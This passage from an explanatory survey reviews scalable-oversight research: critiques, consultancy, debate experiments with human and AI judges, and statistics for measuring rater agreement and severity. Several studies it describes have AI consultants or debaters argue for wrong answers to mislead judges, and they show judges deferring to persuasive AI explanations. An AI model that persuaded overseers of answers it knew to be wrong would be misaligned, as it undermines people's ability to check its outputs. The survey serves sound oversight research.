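People using the model did better than the model alone and better than they had without it, but they also became overconfident on the exam questions. Their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. Even at maximum confidence, the weighted vote was right only 81% of the time. The experiment had only five participants per task, and the researchers left out the best one on each because that person did better unaided than the model. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked.

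*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reexamined the transcripts and found a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. Participants were right more often after shorter conversations, and most often when they hadn't consulted the model. They may have answered on their own when they knew the answer and accepted the model's when they didn't.

A rough calculation shows how well that strategy could work. If people know the answers to 43% of the questions and guess among four options on the rest, they will be right 57% of the time, as the unaided participants were. If instead of guessing they copy a model that is right 57% of the time, as this one was with a plain prompt, they will reach about 75%. This matches the experiment's result, even though the calculation assumes that nobody spots a mistake on a question they couldn't have answered alone. The transcripts don't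 prove that participants worked this way, since harder questions may just have taken longer to discuss. But if they did, the benefit will shrink as models improve, because people can improve on the model's answers only when they know something it doesn't.

Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern for the stories, whose answers nobody could know in advance. Participants described asking the model for a quotation from the story and checking it against the text, which let them see a reason for the answer themselves.

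### Critiques

In a critique, an AI system describes what may be wrong with an output, and the rater checks the objections before deciding. A good critique can help the rater understand the output as well as judge it better. If a critic reports that the bank program drops accounts with a zero balance, the biologist can run the program on a test database that contains such an account. If the account disappears, the biologist knows one reason why the program is wrong. But a critique that finds no fault wouldn't explain why a program is right.

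Raters need a way to check objections, because critics also invent faults. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs are faulty. A critic correctly identifies the fault in 80 of those, but also raises a false objection to 270 of the 900 sound programs. A rater who believes every objection will reject 350 programs, 270 of them sound.

Early studies at OpenAI found that AI critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries (William Saunders and colleagues, 2022) and in code (Nat McAleese and colleagues, 2024). CriticGPT, the critic in the code study, did better than individual people, but according to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

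Advice that a rater can't assess may even distract from simpler faults. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), business users looked for flaws in data analyses by an AI system. In one task, the system was supposed to find the best price within a range but had tried only one price. Eight of the nine people who saw its steps clearly laid out noticed this, compared with four of another nine who also saw alternative methods it could have used. The groups were small, so the difference could be partly luck, and on half of the tasks the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws. But those flaws had little to do with the alternatives, which were often too technical for the users to judge.

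*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps a judge, using AI judges in place of people. A stronger model solved programming or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of the five pairs of models tested, the critic improved the judge's verdicts, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and made no difference to the results.

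The judges in those two pairs also did less checking once they had a critic. One worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It summarised the critic's opinion instead. In the three successful pairs, a single critique brought almost all of the benefit, and further argument between the two sides hardly ever changed the verdict. Human raters may behave differently, but a developer can likewise check whether the critic is better than the unaided raters and whether the raters test its claims.

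### Showing evidence and dividing the work

Rater assistance is a broader term for AI help with part of the rating task, such as finding sources. More help isn't always better. Google DeepMind researchers warn in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that a rater who is "spoon-fed" the answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to the assistant.

Jain and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tested how much an assistant should show participants who were judging the factual accuracy of single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model. The assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as the assistant's confidence.

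They first used this confidence to divide the work between the AI and people. The AI verdict stood if more than 62% of the runs agreed, and people judged the remaining 280 of the 1,918 sentences.

| Who judged | Correct on the 280 uncertain sentences | Correct on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| People alone, by majority vote | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| AI when confident, otherwise unaided people | 71.3% | 89.3% |
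| AI when confident, otherwise people shown evidence | 84.5% | 91.3% |

Dividing the work helped because the AI system's confidence was well calibrated and people found different sentences difficult than it did. But this division gives the rater no understanding, and nobody checks the sentences on which the AI system is confident. The published percentages imply that it was wrong about roughly 125 of those, which is about three-quarters of the errors left in the best arrangement. A developer could estimate this error rate by also sending people a random sample of the confident verdicts.

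Jain and colleagues then varied the help people got with the uncertain sentences. With only search results and quotations, participants were right 79% of the time when the AI verdict was right, up from 71% without help. When the AI verdict was wrong, this evidence did not make them less accurate. People who also saw the AI's explanation and verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but did clearly worse than people without help when it was wrong. These gains and losses largely cancelled out. Participants who saw two opposing explanations, as in a very short debate, did about as well as people with no help.

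People who see only quotations still have to work out what the quotations imply about the sentence, so this aid requires raters to understand more on their own. But the participants only had to choose a label, and nobody tested whether they could explain their choice.

In a later round, showing people evidence no longer made a clear difference to their accuracy, and showing them the full explanation, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. These participants came from the same pool but had more practice, and individual accuracy without help had risen from 75% to 83%. Practice may also explain some of the earlier gain from evidence, because the 84.5% came from a later group than the 71.3%. A developer who adopts an aid should therefore keep testing some raters without it.

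### Consultancy

In consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer while a judge questions it. Researchers usually choose the answer at random, so the consultant argues for the wrong one half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for whichever answer it considers right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in open consultancy.

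The two versions set very different standards for other aids to beat. If researchers assign the consultant's answers at random, a judge who always agrees with the consultant gets 50% of the questions right. If the consultant chooses the answer and is right 75% of the time, the same judge gets 75% right.

Recchia and colleagues used the harder comparison, between assisted people and the model alone, in two experiments. In the first, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 before answering difficult questions with two possible answers. Half of them also read AI-written arguments for both answers. Those who only chatted were right 69% of the time, while the model alone was right 75%. Those who also read the arguments were right 73% of the time, which was not clearly different from the model.

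The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question they saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and knew that its answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". They spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received an AI-written list of six things to look into. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Both groups could have reached 75% by accepting every GPT-4 answer.

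Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Many wrote that they had found nothing to contradict it and took this as confirmation. But someone who doesn't know surgery may not recognize a contradiction. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, specialists thought only 39% of the suggested topics in the lists were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

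Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. The research still helped somewhat, since participants moved less towards GPT-4's wrong answers than towards its right ones. The result covers only these simple aids, but it is a warning for both standards. Twenty minutes of reading can make people feel they understand more, and some of the confidence it added was in wrong answers.

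### Debates about hidden texts

Debate adds an opponent who benefits from pointing out what a consultant would leave out. The first experiments with human judges were discouraging. In 2022 Alicia Parrish, Bowman and colleagues had people argue for opposite answers to hard questions about stories. Neither one nor two rounds of argument clearly improved the judges' accuracy.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tried longer debates and more skilled debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. A debate went as follows:

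1. Both debaters read a short science fiction story. The judge saw only a question about it and two possible answers.
2. Each debater wrote an opening statement for an assigned answer without seeing the other's.
3. Debaters could include short quotations, which the software marked as genuine.
4. The judge stated a probability for each answer and could ask questions.
5. The judge then either ended the debate or gave up 0.05 points for another round.

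Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. In consultancy, a person arguing for the wrong answer succeeded 40% of the time. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate lost its advantage: judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 chose its quotations badly and was worse than people at defending a false answer.

The judges took part between February and August 2023 and learned the right answer after each debate, so they had far more practice and feedback than most raters get. Even so, when they were at least 95% sure at the end of a debate, they were right only 88% of the time. The scoring penalized such mistakes heavily. Before any deduction for extra rounds, a judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, which is −1 for answering 50%, −0.07 for being 95% sure and right, and −4.3 for being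 95% sure and wrong. Debate judges averaged −0.89. Consultancy judges were right 74% of the time but averaged −1.24, so they would have scored better by answering "50%" at once.

Michael and colleagues also examined the judges' mistakes. In 38% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In consultancy, the typical problem was that the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which happened in 52% of mistakes.

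Judges saw only about 3.5% of a story during a debate. They could understand why a quotation supported an answer, but they couldn't check whether the rest of the story contradicted the answer. For that, they had to rely on the rules of the debate and trust that the opponent would have quoted any contradicting passage.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) obtained similar results with newer AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% without help. People who can read the stories get about 89% right. Khan and colleagues had trained 30 judges and kept 21, based on their agreement with others and the quality of their explanations, without using the answer key. These judges got no feedback during the test and tended to be underconfident after debates. They were at least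 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and were right on 94% of those. Letting judges ask the debaters questions did not improve accuracy.

Verified quotations were essential to this success. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could make up a story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

### Debates about facts people may already have wrong

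Most raters already have beliefs about the subject they are judging, unlike people judging a story they have never read, and some of these beliefs are false. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate can correct such beliefs. Their experiments had 507 participants and covered ten scientific and technological subjects. In each condition, about half of the participants began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

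Participants first chose between two specific statements and said how confident they were. They then read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Each person judged only one debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which was statistically significant. In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but people became more confident.

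This is good evidence that debate changed some minds in the right direction, but the judges were still not very reliable. The percentages fit 38 correct answers from 92 people before the debate and 53 after. With so few people, the true accuracy after a debate could be from about 47% to 67%, so it may be no better than chance. The debate group also started unusually low, compared with 50% to 52% in the other conditions, so part of the rise may be a return to normal after unlucky first guesses.

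Combining several judges' votes gave the best result. In confidence-weighted voting, each vote counts in proportion to the judge's stated confidence. If one judge chooses A with a confidence of 90 and two choose B with 40 each, A wins by 90 to 80. Group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it with confidence-weighted voting, and from 43.1% to 62.5% with a simple majority vote. The percentages fit 72 groups, so weighting the votes produced only two more correct decisions after the debate. Carro and colleagues calculated both results from judgements they had already collected for other conditions, so voting still needs to be tested in a separate experiment. When people discussed the debate with each other, their accuracy hardly changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%.

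Confidence was a useful sign of accuracy. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61% of all verdicts after the debate were right, compared with 75% of those where the judge's confidence was at least 85. Only 28% of verdicts met that threshold. Judges rated their confidence from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident" rather than as a probability, so the experiment can't show whether they were calibrated.

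Carro and colleagues also ran a test that bears on understanding, in which some participants read a debate about one statement and then answered a different question on the same subject. For example, someone might read a debate about American policy towards supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then be asked whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. A reader who had learned from the debate that such aircraft carried passengers should find that question easier.

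Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the related one, which was not a significant improvement. Carro and colleagues still suggest that the benefit carries over, because people who answered the question under debate scored almost the same, at 57.6%. But the uncertainty is too large to support this, since the true difference between the two groups could be about 13 to 15 percentage points in either direction. The test therefore doesn't show whether judges understood the subject better or had only picked the more convincing side. Even a clear improvement would show only that they had learned a general fact from the debate, and they might still be unable to explain what was wrong with the losing argument.

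### Why the results differ

The experiments with human judges produced very different levels of accuracy:

| Experiment | What the judges lacked | One side argued | Both sides argued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | The story | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 78% | 88% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | Specialist knowledge | 69% | 73% |
| Carro and colleagues | Specialist knowledge | 49% | 58% |

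Hidden information explains much of the difference. A judge who hasn't read the story can learn a decisive fact from one genuine quotation. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, with AI judges in place of people. When only the debaters could see the text, judges were more accurate with debate than when they answered directly, but less accurate than when they read the text themselves. When judges and debaters had the same information, as in mathematics and logic problems, debate helped little or not at all. Much of the early success may therefore reflect debaters' skill at finding relevant passages more than judges' ability to follow a difficult argument.

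Whether debate helps also depends on the gap in skill between judge and debaters. In the tasks without a hidden text, Kenton and colleagues' weakest judge did better without a debate, probably because it couldn't make use of the arguments. So did a judge as capable as the debaters. Any benefit was small and went to judges between these two levels. People may not fit this pattern, since Carro and colleagues' human judges gained from debate despite a presumably large gap. One of their AI judges, GPT-5.2, improved from 85% to 90%, while another, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

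Another way to handle a wide gap is to give the judge an easier question. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI systems work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. As in prover-estimator debate, the judge may then understand the deciding point without understanding the whole output.

Prior beliefs make the judge's task harder, because an argument has to change the judge's mind as well as supply a fact. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 with people who were sceptical of it. Both groups judged claims more accurately after debate than after consultancy, but the improvement was larger among those who accepted the consensus. When judges who accepted the consensus stayed wrong, consultancy raised their confidence about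 twice as much as debate did (20.0% against 9.9%). Raters who know that an AI system is usually right also have a prior belief, and in Recchia and colleagues' experiments it favoured the answer they were supposed to check.

These explanations are hard to separate because the experiments differ in several ways. The judges with the best results couldn't see the text, had no strong opinions about it, and had practiced for weeks or months. The judges with the worst results had no hidden text to learn from, often started with a false belief, and judged only one debate.

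How successful an aid appears also depends on what it is compared with. The studies led by Michael, Khan and Carro all made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half of the time, while a real AI system would usually argue for what it takes to be right. When Kenton and colleagues let the AI system choose, their judges often accepted its wrong answers in consultancy. Adding an opponent made the judges much better at noticing wrong answers but slightly worse at accepting right ones. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose an opponent raises the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects from 20% to 50%, but lowers the share of right answers the judge accepts from 95% to 88%. If the system is right 70% of the time, the judge's overall accuracy rises from 72.5% to 76.6%. If it is right 95% of the time, accuracy falls from about 91% to 86%, though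 the judge still catches more than twice as many mistakes.

The biologist judging the bank program can read every line of it, so the strong results from experiments where judges couldn't read the story are a poor guide to how much a debate would help. The closest evidence comes from Kenton and colleagues and from Elasky and colleagues, who ran tests with code that the judges could see but used AI systems as judges. To test human judges, a developer could run a sandwiching experiment on programs that engineers have already checked. Non-programmers would judge some programs with a debate, some with a single critique and some with only the AI system's own verdict. They would then explain what each faulty program does wrong. Their verdicts would show whether the aid improves their hit rate, and their explanations would show whether it helps them understand the programs.

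## Measuring consistency and agreement

When nobody has checked the programs, a developer has no correct verdicts to score raters against. The developer can still compare each rater's verdicts with that rater's earlier ones and with other raters' verdicts, and check whether some raters are stricter than others. These comparisons can reveal mistakes, but they can't show that a rater is right.

### The same rater, twice

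Test-retest consistency is the share of items on which a rater gives the same verdict on two occasions. To measure it, the tester puts some outputs back in the queue a few weeks later, mixed with new ones, without telling the rater. If the gap is too short, the rater may remember the first verdict.

When raters compare two answers, the tester should also swap left and right the second time. Otherwise, a rater who always picks the answer on the left will look perfectly consistent. AI judges need the same check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research and found that swapping the order of two proposals changed models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points.

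Inconsistency sets an upper limit on accuracy. Suppose the biologist judges 60 programs twice and reverses 12 verdicts. Each program either works or doesn't, so one of the two verdicts on each of those 12 programs must be wrong. At least 12 of the 120 verdicts are therefore wrong, and the biologist can't have been right more than 90% of the time. Actual accuracy may be much lower, because the biologist could have been wrong both times about many of the other 48 programs.

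### Agreement between raters

Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which two raters give the same verdict. It can mislead when most outputs are good, because two raters who pass almost everything will nearly always agree, even if they don't read the outputs. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure called kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose one rater passes a share a of the outputs and the other passes a share b. If they handed out their verdicts at random, they would both pass a × b of the outputs and both fail (1 − a) × (1 − b). The agreement expected by chance is therefore

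p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If the observed agreement is p_o, the raters beat chance by p_o − p_e. Raters who always agreed would beat it by 1 − p_e. Kappa is the ratio of the two:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The table applies the formula to two batches of 100 outputs. In each batch, the raters disagree on 10 outputs, and each rater is stricter on 5 of them.

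| | Mostly good batch | Balanced batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 85 | 45 |
| Both fail | 5 | 45 |
| Raters disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% |
| Kappa | 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44 | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 |

The lower kappa reflects a real weakness in the raters' agreement. In the mostly good batch, at least one rater failed 15 outputs, but both failed only 5 of them, so the raters usually disagree about which outputs are faulty. In the balanced batch, both failed 45 of the 55 outputs that at least one rater failed. The lower kappa is also much less precise because it depends on so few failures. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.12 to 0.77, compared with 0.68 to 0.92 for the balanced batch.

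Some researchers think kappa is too harsh when one verdict dominates, so they also report Kilem Gwet's AC1. AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average pass rate. For the mostly good batch, that estimate is only 18%, which gives an AC1 of 0.88. For the balanced batch, AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) reports both measures because most of its labels were "appropriate".

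AC1 is best used alongside kappa, because two raters who each pass a random 95% of outputs without reading them would get an AC1 of about 0.90 but a kappa of about 0.

Krippendorff's alpha is the better choice when there are more than two raters, when each rater saw only some of the outputs, or when raters use a scale instead of pass or fail. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On a scale from 1 to 5, it can treat a gap of three points as worse than a gap of one. Weighted kappa does this for two raters, usually by squaring the gap. Alpha doesn't solve the problem of lopsided verdicts, since it gives 0.45 for the mostly good batch.

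High agreement on one verdict can hide disagreement about another, whichever measure a tester chooses. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two doctors and a panel of three AI judges classified 95 simulated conversations in which patients pressured an AI model. Kappa between the panel and each doctor was about 0.95 on whether the model gave in. But the panel never used the category "avoidance", which one doctor applied to 5% of the conversations and the other to 11%.

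### Differences in severity

Kappa also doesn't show whether one rater is stricter than the other. Suppose the same rater is the stricter one in all 10 disagreements in the mostly good batch. That rater then fails 15 outputs and the other fails 5, yet kappa rises slightly, to 0.46.

Raters often differ in severity, the tendency to give lower scores than others give to the same outputs. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people labelled the same 168 images, and their average scores ranged from 0.82 to 1.26. In *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026), clinicians rated 150 answers from a maternal health AI assistant, and their agreement on safety was 0.04 on a measure where 1 is perfect. This was partly because they differed in severity and partly because the scores fell in a narrow range.

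Rater severity has little effect on a comparison of two models if the same raters score both, but it can distort the comparison if different raters score each model. If Ana scores only model X and gives it an average of 5, while Ben scores only model Y and gives it an average of 6, model Y may be better or Ben may be more lenient. If they both also score 20 of the same outputs and Ben's scores are a point higher on average, leniency probably explains the gap.

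Psychometric models make this correction for many raters at once. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use the many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. In its simplest form, for pass or fail verdicts, it is

ln(chance of a pass / chance of a fail) = θ − ρ

where θ is the output's quality and ρ is the rater's severity. An output with a quality of 1 has an 88% chance of passing with a lenient rater whose severity is −1, but only a 50% chance with a strict rater whose severity is 1. The software looks for the values of θ and ρ that best fit all the verdicts. For ratings on a scale, the model becomes

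ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

P_k is the chance that the rater gives score k, and δ is the difficulty of scoring well on a criterion such as accuracy. The threshold τ_k measures how reluctant this rater is to move from score k − 1 to score k. The thresholds can show which raters stay in the middle of the scale, a different habit from being strict.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings of news article summaries from a dataset published by OpenAI. Fifteen trained raters had scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Some summaries were written by 17 versions of AI models, some were written by people, and others were just an article's first three sentences. Where at least two raters had scored the same summary, weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish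 attribute these low figures to many raters giving mostly 7s.

Three of the raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly strict. Rater 10, one of the strict raters, also tended to give scores near the middle of the scale. T5 had the highest average score of the AI models. After correction for these differences between raters, two models trained on human feedback moved above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Strict raters, including Rater 10, had scored one of those two models.

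The new ranking is tentative. Many summaries had scores from only one rater, so the correction depended on overlap between raters elsewhere in the data. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately to each source of summaries because they couldn't estimate a version that included the source as a factor, and separate fits don't automatically put results on the same scale. They call the work a proof of concept and recommend three to five raters per output, with plenty of overlap.

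Even a well-fitted model measures each rater's severity only relative to the other raters. If all 15 are too lenient, their shared leniency becomes the baseline. In Afrasyab's study, two independent clinicians judged whether AI models had responded appropriately when a question lacked important information. One approved 52% of the 50 responses and the other 70%, while four AI judges approved between 66% and 84%. A severity model could adjust for these differences, but it couldn't determine who had the right standard. Latent-class models are designed to estimate each rater's error rate from patterns of agreement, but they rely on further assumptions about how the errors arise.

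### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

A rater who gives every output a 5 is perfectly consistent and perfectly useless. David Weiss and James Shanteau designed a measure for assessing experts without correct answers that also takes account of discrimination, and presented it in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS, is

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

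To calculate the ratio of discrimination to inconsistency, the tester has a rater score several outputs at least twice each. Discrimination is the variance of the outputs' average scores, multiplied by the number of times the rater scored each output. Inconsistency is the average variance among scores for the same output. Statisticians call this ratio the F-ratio from analysis of variance.

In the example below, three raters score four programs twice on a scale from 1 to 10. Program A is the best and program D the worst, but the tester doesn't know this.

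| Program | Careful rater | Erratic rater | Rater who scores by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 8 | 9, 5 | 2, 3 |
| B | 7, 6 | 3, 7 | 4, 5 |
| C | 5, 4 | 6, 4 | 6, 7 |
| D | 3, 2 | 1, 5 | 8, 9 |
| Discrimination | 13.3 | 5.3 | 13.3 |
| Inconsistency | 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| CWS | 26.7 | 0.8 | 26.7 |

The careful rater's average scores are 8.5, 6.5, 4.5 and 2.5. Their variance is 6.67, which doubles to 13.3 because each program has two scores. Two scores one point apart have a variance of 0.5, so the index is 13.3 / 0.5 = 26.7. The erratic rater's index is below 1, so that rater's scores differ no more between programs than for the same program.

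The rater who scores by length believes longer programs are better. In this batch they are worse, so the rater ranks all four in exactly the wrong order but still gets the same index as the careful rater. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two raters.

Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, therefore describe a high index as necessary but not sufficient for good performance. They tested the index on tasks with known answers, using 20 students doing mental arithmetic and 12 experienced golfers putting at a target. They ranked the participants by the index and again by accuracy. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, agreement between the two rankings was 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for golf.

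Ranking participants by how close they came to the group's average response worked better (0.70 for arithmetic and 0.89 for golf). But the method works only if the group is roughly right on average, as people tend to be when adding numbers.

The index is therefore more useful for rejecting raters than for approving them. A developer can drop the erratic rater without knowing anything about the programs. Comparisons are fair only if the raters score the same outputs, because a batch with a wider range of quality makes discrimination easier.

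### AI judges in Rwanda

AI judges can be far more consistent than people and still apply a different standard. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI judges with six Rwandan clinicians. The judges scored answers to questions from community health workers from 1 to 5 on each of 11 criteria. AI models wrote most of the answers, and other clinicians wrote the rest.

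| Who was compared | Average weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| An AI judge with itself, on repeated runs | 0.90 |
| Two AI judges | 0.53 |
| Two clinicians | 0.32 |
| An AI judge and a clinician | 0.22 |

The clinicians' agreement was low even though they had discussed any scores more than one point apart. But by Krippendorff's alpha, which Williams and colleagues used because each clinician had scored only some of the answers, the clinicians agreed slightly more than the AI judges did (0.55 compared with 0.50). The researchers attribute this reversal to a few AI judges that differed from the rest. For example, GPT-5 was much stricter than the clinicians, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more lenient.

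Williams and colleagues then tested whether each AI judge gave the same scores as the clinicians on average. They counted a judge as equivalent on a criterion if they could be 95% sure that its expected score was within 0.2 points of the clinicians'. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, met this standard on four of the 11 criteria, and the best combination of judges met it on five. The test compared only averages, so a judge that met the standard could still disagree with clinicians about individual answers.

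The AI judges agreed with each other most closely about demographic bias, which was also where they differed most worryingly from the clinicians. Almost all the AI judges gave every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians found possible bias in some answers. Anyone who looked only at agreement among the AI judges would have considered demographic bias one of their most reliable criteria.

The clinicians' scores are also an imperfect standard. Clinicians were much more likely to give a high score to an answer written by another clinician, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that an AI judge may sometimes disagree with them because its score is more accurate. The AI judges were 2025 models working from a simple prompt, so newer models may match clinicians more often, but that would not show that the clinicians were right.

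In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), AI systems and scientists assessed comments from reviews of scientific papers. Agreement (AC1) on whether a comment was significant was 0.83 to 0.88 between two AI systems, 0.44 between two scientists, and 0.43 to 0.55 between an AI system and a scientist. The AI systems seemed to share a standard of their own, but the study had no direct evidence of whether that standard was better or worse than the scientists'. People can share a mistaken standard too, as the A/B test practitioners did.

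### TASTE and the human ceiling

For some tasks, expert opinion is the only yardstick available. TASTE consists of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and a model scores a point when it prefers the same proposal as an experienced researcher. Baig and colleagues made the labels as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions.
2. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety took part, with four assigned to each question. They scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.
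3. The four researchers split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and then each researcher revised their own scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. That researcher's preference became the label.
5. They limited each proposal to ten appearances, which reduced 166 pairs to 92.

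Each label is one person's opinion, and a single researcher supplied 38 of the 92. To see whether others agreed, Baig and colleagues used scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the labeler. The two proposals in a pair often had different reviewers, so Baig and colleagues drew one score at random for each proposal and counted the higher-scoring proposal as the preferred one. That preference matched the label for 77% of the 85 pairs that weren't tied.

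The estimate could have been anywhere from 70% to 82%, depending on which pairs Baig and colleagues dropped when they applied the limit of ten. They also give a more conventional figure of 83%, but it covers only the 50 of 92 pairs in which the same researcher had scored both proposals.

It also applies only to proposals about which someone felt strongly. Before discussion and filtering, researchers from different pairs agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards across all confidence levels. Among verdicts given with strong confidence after discussion, agreement was 68%, and requiring a gap of at least two points raised it further.

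Developers often call a figure like 77% the human ceiling, but a judge could score higher. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that the labels and the other researchers' preferences are each right with probability h and err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

h² + (1 − h)² = 0.77, which gives h ≈ 0.87

A judge who was always right would then match 87% of the labels. The other researchers match only 77% because some mismatches come from errors in the labels and others from their own errors. But if the researchers share a misconception, their accuracy could be much lower than 87%, and a model without that misconception would be marked wrong for some correct answers.

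A model could also beat 77% without judging better than the researchers, for instance by learning the tastes of the one who supplied 38 labels. So far this is hypothetical, because the best model Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and most others were close to chance.

On other tasks, AI judges have agreed with people as closely as people agree with each other. In *InsightPro* (2026), experts' scores for research ideas had a correlation of 0.57 with one another and 0.59 with GPT-6 Astra's scores. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, weighted kappa averaged 0.53 between pairs of four people, but was 0.73 between the AI judge and the majority verdict of all four. A majority verdict is usually steadier than any one person's, which could explain the higher agreement. When people agree so little, matching them is weak evidence that a judge is accurate.

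### When more than one verdict is right

Raters can also disagree without either of them being wrong. Baig and colleagues recorded the TASTE discussions and classified the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct these mistakes. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work in new situations. An experiment might settle these disagreements. In another 21%, they weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and there may be no correct weighting.

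Agreement between raters depends on the criterion. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), an AI judge and clinicians assessed answers about hospital patients. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.53 for accuracy but only 0.24 for the quality of communication, where the clinicians' verdicts were more a matter of style.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating task indeterminate if an item can have more than one correct rating. They distinguish three reasons why ratings vary: raters may interpret the task differently, make careless errors, or consider several ratings reasonable but have to choose one. The last, called forced choice, can make very different opinions look the same.

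Suppose raters have to say whether two online comments are toxic:

| What raters think | Comment A | Comment B |
|---|---|---|
| Only "yes" is reasonable | 20% | 30% |
| Only "no" is reasonable | 30% | 70% |
| Both are reasonable | 50% | 0% |
| Raters who choose "yes" when they have to pick one | 30% | 30% |

For comment A, one in five of the undecided raters chooses "yes", which adds 10 percentage points to the 20% who were sure. Both comments then get 30% "yes", although 70% of raters would accept "yes" for comment A and only 30% would for comment B. A website that hides anything most people could reasonably call toxic should hide comment A and keep comment B, but it can't tell from these results which is which.

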